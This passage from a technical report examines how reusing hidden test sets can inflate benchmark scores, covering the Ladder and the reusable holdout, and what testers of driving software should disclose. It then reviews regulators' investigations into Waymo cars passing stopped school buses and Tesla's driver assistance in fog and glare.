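*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how far a cheat could inflate a test score with random guesses. Suppose a system must say whether someone is in the car's path in each of the 156 images. The cheat submits 100 lists of random yes-or-no answers and keeps those that score at least 50%. By luck, most of these have slightly more right answers than wrong ones, so a majority vote among them gets about 67% right. On new images, the cheat would still be right only half the time, so the score is 17 points too high. With 500 random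 lists, it would be about 34 points too high. For 500 systems fixed in advance, Hoeffding's formula gives an error of only 18 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains that with $k$ submissions and $n$ images, the possible error grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$ when developers adapt to earlier scores, but only with $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ when they don't.

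### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it is clearly better than the developer's previous best. Their method, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The host chooses a step size, such as 5 percentage points.
2. A developer submits a version, and the host calculates its failure rate on the hidden cases.
3. If this rate is lower than the last published one by more than the step, the host rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and publishes it.
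4. Otherwise, the host repeats the last published rate.

The table shows how this might work for five versions tested on 156 cases.

| Version | Failed cases | Actual failure rate | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 39.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 58 | 37.2% | 40% |
| 3 | 53 | 34.0% | 35% |
| 4 | 56 | 35.9% | 35% |
| 5 | 44 | 28.2% | 30% |

With steps of 5 points, the published rate can improve at most about 20 times, however many versions the developer submits, so the developer can learn little about individual cases from the scores. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a test with 4,000 hidden labels. An ordinary leaderboard gave the random answers a much too good score, while the Ladder's score was off by no more than expected from chance.

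A second form of the Ladder needs no fixed step. The host publishes a new score only if the improvement is larger than the standard error of the difference between the old and new versions of the system. If the new version passes eight cases that the old one failed and fails three that it passed, the gain is 3.2 points and the standard error is 2.1, so the host publishes the score. If it fixes five cases and breaks three, the gain is 1.3 points and the standard error is 1.8, so the old score stays. Blum and Hardt applied this method to 1,785 real submissions to a competition on Kaggle, an online platform for machine-learning contests, and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had.

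The Ladder's mathematical guarantee is useless for small test sets. With 156 cases and 100 submissions, it ensures only that the published rate is within about 63 points of the true one, even with the best choice of step. Guaranteeing a rate within 10 points would take about 34,000 cases, compared with about 415 for 100 systems fixed in advance. The Ladder may do much better than its guarantee, as it did in the simulation, but a tester can't promise this. Developers can also get around it by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

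In a safety test, the Ladder also hides improvements that matter. If a developer halves its miss rate from 4% to 2%, a Ladder with 5-percentage-point steps will not show the change.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a method that can answer more detailed questions, such as how often the software misses people in rain. The developer has full access to a training set, while the host keeps a second set, the holdout, to itself. For each question, the host does the following:

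1. It calculates the answer on both sets.
2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the answer from the training set. The host adds a little random noise to the threshold each time.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the answer from the holdout with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

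If the software misses 4% of people in rain in the training set and 5% in the holdout, the developer will usually be told 4% and learn only that the two sets roughly agree. If it misses 12% in the holdout, the developer might be told 11.6%, because the reported figure includes added noise. This noise makes it hard to work out the result for any single case.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the labels were coin flips, so no program's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes. They selected attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the ordinary holdout was over 63%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

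The guarantee again requires far more data than most testers have. Under the theorem, answering 100 questions to within 10 percentage points requires more than a million holdout cases. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not meant to be used directly, and their experiment worked with far fewer cases.

An independent tester's holdout comes from different roads than the developer's training data, and often from different cameras. The two answers will therefore often differ by more than the threshold even if the developer has not overfitted, which would soon use up the budget. To avoid this, the tester can collect the comparison set in the same way as the holdout and give it to the developer.

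Both methods protect the accuracy of scores, but neither gives the developer a single failed image.

### Less overfitting than feared

Researchers have looked for adaptive overfitting in benchmarks that thousands of people have used for years, and found surprisingly little. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using images from the same website and period as the original and the same labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new set, but the models' ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model from 82.9% to 72.2%.

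Each extra point of accuracy on the old set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. This suggests that years of tuning on the old images did not cause the drop, because the newer models would then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, they got almost exactly the original accuracies.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for overfitting in 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, which it uses for scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. In most competitions the two parts are random samples of the same data, so a large gap between their scores would point to overfitting. Even with up to 35,000 submissions, the effect was usually less than one percentage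 point.

Reusing a test set may cause little overfitting partly because models tend to make similar errors. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Testing many similar models gives fewer chances for one to score well by luck than testing many different ones. Blum and Hardt also suggest that developers who only check whether a new version clearly beats the previous best are in effect already following the Ladder algorithm. Overfitting still occurs. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a study of automated tuning on reused validation data, found it in about 40% of runs.

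The exceptions on Kaggle are a reason to worry about small driving tests. One competition had a public test set of only 90 cases, and another had about 4,000 recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. WildDash 2 has far fewer, with 776 hidden images. A driving test with 10,000 frames from a few drives is also more like the recordings of seven people than like 10,000 separate photographs.

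No one seems to have repeated Recht and colleagues' experiment on a driving benchmark. *Challenges in Designing Datasets and Validation for Autonomous Driving* (2019) warns of overfitting to standard datasets but does not measure the effect. It also says that nobody reports how often a model failed before its developers had tweaked it enough. Testing detectors on other existing datasets is not a substitute, because the roads, cameras and labels change too. A proper replication would record the same districts again with the same sensors and labelling rules, then check whether newer detectors keep their lead.

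These studies also cover only one kind of feedback, in which developers saw their scores but not the answers to the test cases. The results give good reason not to worry much about publishing a total score for a large test set, but they don't show that a tester can give developers the failed cases and keep using those cases in the test.

### What to disclose

A tester can choose among four main policies, or combine them.

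| Policy | What the developer learns | What the tester loses |
|---|---|---|
| Total score only | Whether a version is better overall | Little, if the test set is large |
| Scores by hazard | Which conditions to work on | More, especially if few cases show a hazard |
| Examples from a matched second set | What such failures look like, with recordings it can replay | The cost of a second set |
| Full release, then replacement | Every failure | The whole test set, and an easy comparison with earlier scores |

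**Scores by hazard** help a developer decide whether to work on rain or darkness without seeing any test images, but the groups can be tiny. In WildDash 2, about 12 hidden street scenes probably have heavy rain, snow or fog in the air. With 12 pass/fail cases, Hoeffding's formula gives an error of 39 points for a single system. If a group has only one image, its score reveals the result for that image. A tester could combine small groups and report only those with at least 100 independent cases, for which the error is about 14 points.

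**A matched second set** lets the developer study failures while the tester keeps other cases hidden. The tester collects twice as many cases as the test needs and randomly assigns all the cases from each street to either a public or a hidden half. After the developer trains on the public half, the result on the hidden half shows how well the repair works on new cases. The gap between the results on the two halves shows how much of the apparent progress was specific to the public cases.

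**Full release** is the right choice when a failure is dangerous and the developer can't reproduce it from similar examples, because evidence that cars on the road are missing pedestrians matters more than protecting a test. The tester should then retire the whole set, not just the released cases. If a system misses 10 of 300 pedestrians and the tester removes those 10, the same software will miss none of the other 290. By the rule of three, that result would suggest a miss rate below about 1%, although the system missed 3.3% in the original test.

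The replacement test set may be easier or harder than the original. Recht and colleagues found it "astonishingly hard" to match the original test sets, even with detailed documentation. If a company's old version missed 15% of pedestrians in the original set and its new version misses 16% in the replacement, nobody can tell whether the software got worse. The simplest solution is to run the old version on the replacement too. If the old version misses 21% of the pedestrians there, the update has helped.

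Most safety tests would probably work best with a public set of cases for repairs and a matched hidden set. The tester would use the hidden set only for major software versions, then release and replace it. If several companies take the test, the tester should release the cases to all of them at the same time, so that none has a head start.

### The rules of driving benchmarks

Driving benchmarks mostly give out total scores and try to limit how often developers can request them. KITTI asks participants to do all their tuning on the training data and upload only the final results for each paper. It can't easily check how they arrived at those results, but since July 2016 it has limited them to three submissions a month for each benchmark. Each applicant may have only one account. KITTI reviews applications by hand and accepts them only from researchers submitting a paper to a specific conference.

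Other hosts set different limits:

- Cityscapes' *Benchmark Suite* requires an account and calculates its scores over the whole test set.
- WildDash records names, institutions and IP addresses to prevent double submissions. It publishes visualisations of each entry's results as well as scores by hazard. WildDash also treats it as cheating if a developer applies extra processing only to the negative test cases.
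- The CARLA leaderboard's *Terms and conditions* give each team a budget of simulation time and a monthly maximum number of submissions. Teams submit their software, and the organisers run it.
- A 2021 challenge with WoodScape, a set of fisheye-camera images from cars, allowed 100 submissions, according to a forum post by RobertWood (2021), *I made 4 submissions not 7*.
- SVIRO, a benchmark for recognising who or what is on a car's seats, has released its test labels. Researchers score their own software, and the host asks them to be honest.

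Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test data makes results more reliable. They may be right about large test sets, but a limit has almost no downside and is more important for small ones.

Even with a cap, a developer can label the test images itself. At five minutes an image, labelling 156 images takes 13 hours. Self-labelling matters little for an academic ranking but a lot if a company needs a good score to sell cars. A safety test should therefore keep the images secret as well as the labels.

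### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

To keep the test images secret, the tester has to run the companies' software itself, as the CARLA leaderboard does. Companies may refuse, because their software is a trade secret. The CARLA organisers promise to use submitted code only for evaluation and not to disclose it without the team's consent. A carmaker would probably want a stronger safeguard, such as a sealed computer that the tester can operate but not open. The tester would delete the images from the computer before returning it.

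Test recordings also show people who never agreed to take part. WildDash's dashcam owners gave permission to share their images, but they can't consent for the passers-by they filmed. The tester can blur faces and number plates before releasing a failed case, but this changes the image, and the software may then detect a person it originally missed. The tester should therefore check that the software still fails on the blurred version. Restaging the scene with volunteers avoids the privacy problem, but the new scene may not reproduce the failure.

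Licences can also prevent a developer from using shared failures. KITTI's *Privacy Policy* allows only non-commercial use of the data, so a carmaker can't simply use it to train software for its cars. Testers who want companies to fix the failures they find need permission for commercial use of the data from the start.

The main obstacle to replacing test sets is the work of recording and labelling new ones. At ten encounters an hour, recording 10,000 new encounters takes 1,000 hours of driving, and far more if they all have to be in night rain. If people label 20 frames of each encounter at five minutes a frame, labelling takes almost 17,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. Replacing a quarter of the set each year would spread this work over four years, but some cases would stay in use for four years.

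## Were the failures that outsiders reported repaired?

When children get on or off an American school bus, its red lights flash and a stop sign swings out from its side. Drivers in Texas must then stop and stay stopped. Cameras on Austin's school buses record vehicles that drive past anyway, and from autumn 2025 they repeatedly recorded driverless Waymo cars doing so.

Waymo changed its software within weeks, but its cars kept passing stopped buses. A year later, federal investigators were still trying to determine whether the repair had worked.

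### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the problem to a software version of 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. Most of its driverless cars received this version in mid-September. Waymo had designed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on.

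On 22 September, Waymo's own monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus but continued while the stop arm was out. Waymo later identified this as the first known case. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down its other side while children were getting off. A local television station showed a video of it, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought there had probably been other incidents, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

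Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October a company committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and Waymo installed the fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In the new version, staying still for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way.

On 20 November the Austin school district wrote to Waymo that it had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that five of the 19 happened in November after software updates. Government Technology quotes the district as saying the updates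 were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". But Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five violations may have had the old software.

The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo refused. On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

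Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo also met the district that month to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". A developer would want images of real buses with their lights on to retrain a detector. However, the recall report attributes the failures to prediction and yielding, not detection.

Waymo's robotaxis improperly passed school buses in Austin at least four more times after the November update, bringing the total there to at least two dozen by 23 January 2026, when the NTSB opened its own investigation, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 violations in Austin, and another nine in Atlanta since May 2025.

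On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether a recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The NTSB's investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months and so finish in early 2027. The NTSB can only make recommendations, whereas NHTSA can demand documents and impose penalties.

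### Which failures came from perception?

A car can pass a school bus because it doesn't recognise the signals, or because it recognises them and drives on anyway. The bus's cameras record the same violation in both cases, but the two failures need different repairs. The table separates the incidents by what investigators and Waymo have said about them.

| Incidents | Reported cause | Perception failure? |
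|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | Lights and stop sign not visible from the car's angle, according to Waymo | Partly |
| Incidents covered by the recall, September to November 2025 | Software calculated that the car was blocking the bus | No, by Waymo's account |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Remote worker gave a wrong answer | Possibly, since the car had to ask |
| Other incidents after the fix | Not yet public | Unknown |

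ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* gives Waymo's explanation for the Atlanta incident, which is that the car had come out of a side street on the right of the bus, and the stop arm was on the left. That could explain why the car set off around the front of the bus. It is a weaker explanation for why the car then drove along the bus's whole left side, past the extended arm.

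Waymo says the sensors that detect people and prevent collisions worked throughout the incidents behind the recall. No collisions occurred, which is consistent with this. But software can detect every child around a bus and still misread the bus's lights, so perception could have failed in any of these incidents even if Waymo's statement is true.

The recall also doesn't account for every incident. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, so at least seven of the district's 19 violations are not among them. Waymo may not have been cited for the rest, or they may have had other causes. In Atlanta, any violation between May and mid-August happened before the faulty software existed.

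The incident of 12 January is the best documented. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction at about 7:55 in the morning. The weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights strobing and two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus.

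The immediate cause was therefore human error. Perception may still have contributed, because software that had recognised the lights and arms with high confidence should not have needed help. But Waymo's cars may request help at every stopped school bus as a precaution. NHTSA had already asked Waymo about the role of remote workers and the criteria for letting a car proceed in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It also requested video of each incident and the paths that the software had planned for the car and predicted for others.

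Retraining the detector would not stop a remote worker from giving a wrong answer. Waymo could instead program the car to stay stopped whenever its own sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the worker says. Some cars would then wait too long, for example behind a broken-down bus with its arm stuck out, but waiting is less dangerous than passing a bus while a child may be crossing.

### Has Waymo improved?

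After the fix, Waymo said that it now performed better than human drivers around school buses, and in January it spoke of "material improvement". The early counts from Austin are too small to confirm this. The 19 violations in the district's letter happened over about 14 weeks. From then until 23 January there were about six weeks of school, allowing three weeks for holidays. The same rate would have produced about eight more violations, and the actual number was at least five. Even with no improvement, there would have been roughly a one-in-six chance of five or fewer.

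Waymo's later claim, that it has received no citations since March 2026, is stronger. If violations had continued at the winter's rate, Austin alone would have had about 17 more in the roughly 20 school weeks between March and early November. But not every violation leads to a citation, and the first one that Waymo identified did not. Citations could also have fallen because the cars encountered fewer buses. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate the rate of violations per encounter.

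NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the fix doesn't show that the rate stayed the same, either. Suppose there were two incidents a week for eight weeks before the fix and one a week for 24 weeks afterwards. Then 60% of the 40 incidents would have come after the fix, even though it halved the rate. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the published filing hides the total, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers. Even if the fix did halve the rate, the repair would be incomplete.

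The comparison with human drivers also depends on how often each meets a stopped school bus. Waymo's safety chief pointed out that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. At the pace of its first 24 violations, Waymo would have had about 43 in a 36-week school year, or 0.4% of the human total. Its cars were therefore better than human drivers only if they made up more than about 0.4% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus.

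### What the recall added

Waymo finished installing the fix 23 days before it filed the recall, so the recall did not change the software in any car. The recall was useful because it required Waymo to describe the fault, the cause and the remedy to NHTSA in writing, with dates. NHTSA could later use the completion date, 17 November, to separate incidents before the repair from those after it. Waymo's recall report mentions "successful validation" of the fix but gives no test results, so outsiders could not judge the repair until Waymo's cars had encountered more buses.

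In two later recalls, Waymo limited its cars' driving while it worked on a repair. In one, the software could let a car drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA recorded that Waymo had restricted operations in bad weather and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while the permanent remedy was still in development. In the other, cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA's notice, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could improve the software's detection of such zones. The Austin district had asked for the same kind of temporary limit around school buses.

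### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The investigation of Tesla's driver assistance concerns perception more directly. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone, and low sun, fog or airborne dust can severely degrade their images. The software should then recognise the problem and warn the driver. WildDash's negative test cases similarly require software to report that it can't give a reliable answer. Tesla introduced a *degradation detection* system for this purpose when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021.

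NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, and widened the scope from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3.2 million. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and planned to examine six more.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

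A late alert is of little use. Suppose a car at 65 mph approaches a stationary vehicle in fog, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². To stop in time, the driver needs the alert at least 3.6 seconds before the car would otherwise hit the vehicle. With only one second's warning, the car would hit the vehicle before the driver began to brake.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, so it would have left most of the known failures unrepaired. Nine cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true share in similar crashes could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

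NHTSA also couldn't compare crashes before and after the update, which it could do for Waymo, because in March 2026 it still didn't know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars. Tesla had also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes. NHTSA believes that crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

Tesla has since made a bigger claim, saying in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminated its cameras' loss of performance in glare. This is according to NHTSA's closing document for the first stage, which has the same title. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the tests behind this claim and a list of the software versions that include the feature. For each crash, Tesla must also state whether the car had the feature and whether the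 feature would have helped.

Much of the letter asks for things that an outside tester could not measure on a bought car:

- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- the time between the first appearance of fog or glare, its recognition by the software, and the alert
- the conditions that the software can't recognise
- the miles driven with FSD each month since July 2024
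- how Tesla defines "regressions", a measure it often uses in internal documents
- the test records behind an internal document called "Radar Saves Us"

NHTSA considers that last document relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of a camera-only system, but the public letter doesn't include the document's findings.

Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's requests and faced penalties of up to $27,874 a day for an incomplete response. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the agency agreed the next day. The eight requests include those for the crash records, the photon-counting tests and the list of software changes. The new deadline, 23 September, was 23 months after the investigation opened. Digital Trends' *Five years,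 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as still under way.

NHTSA can close a case without proof that a repair works. It ended an investigation of Tesla's Summon feature, which lets an owner move a parked car by phone, after Tesla had released six updates to improve the detection of blocked cameras. The agency closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it doesn't show how well the cars now detect a blocked camera.

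### Better scores in night tests

Track tests give manufacturers a different kind of feedback because the failures can be repeated by anyone who has a dummy and access to a dark road. All four models that AAA tested at night in both 2019 and 2025 improved. The tests can't show how much of the improvement was a response to the 2019 results, because cameras and software also advanced a great deal in those six years.

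IIHS's night ratings give manufacturers a public target, but a car with a good grade can still fail in conditions slightly different from those tested. The CR-V, for example, had trouble with reflective clothing. If IIHS changed only the dummy's clothes in the next round, some grades could drop even if no car had become worse.

It is also unclear whether higher grades mean fewer real crashes. IIHS's crash figures for pedestrian emergency braking compare cars that have the system with cars that don't, so they can't show whether cars with better night grades have fewer pedestrian crashes in the dark. Researchers would have to compare crash rates by grade. If the better-rated cars had 27% fewer of these crashes, matching the system's overall effect, and both groups drove equally far, a study would need about 325 crashes across both groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

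Improvements in new models also don't automatically reach cars already on the road. Waymo owns its fleet and updated every affected car within 12 days. A 2023 Honda CR-V will still have trouble with reflective clothing unless new software can fix the problem and Honda installs that software in cars it has already sold.

### Who tests the repair?

The three cases differ in what outsiders could demand and what they could check afterwards.

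| | Waymo and school buses | Tesla in poor visibility | Pedestrian tests at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable test | No, only real encounters | No, only real crashes | Yes |
| Data available to outsiders | Bus recordings, and company records through NHTSA | Company records through NHTSA | Warnings and braking, but no object list |
| Deadline | 20 January 2026 for answers to NHTSA | 12 August 2026, partly extended to 23 September | None |
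| Outside check after the repair | Bus cameras kept recording | None described in NHTSA's documents | New runs with newer models |

NHTSA set deadlines for the companies to answer its questions, but not for them to make repairs that worked. In Austin, the most useful check came from the bus cameras, which kept recording whether or not Waymo considered the problem solved. No similar independent source records how Tesla's cars perform in fog, so NHTSA depends on the company's records. NHTSA could fill part of this gap by driving cars with the old and new software towards a soft dummy vehicle in artificial fog and measuring when each car warns the driver.

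A staged test would be harder to design for school buses because the remaining failures seem to be rare. Waymo says its cars safely pass through thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that means 3,000, five violations in six weeks would be one in 3,600 encounters, ignoring any violations outside Austin. At that rate, a tester who parked a bus on a closed road would need almost 11,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Staging makes sense only once the tester knows the cause and can recreate it, for example by placing the car where the old software would have calculated that the car was blocking the bus.

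For rare failures, the fleet's own driving is a better test. At 3,000 encounters a week, one week without a violation would put the violation rate below about one in 1,000, and ten weeks would put it below about one in 10,000. The school district's bus recordings could provide an independent check if the district and Waymo compared a random sample of them with the cars' logs. The sample would have to be drawn from the recordings, because a car that never recognised the bus would not have logged the encounter.
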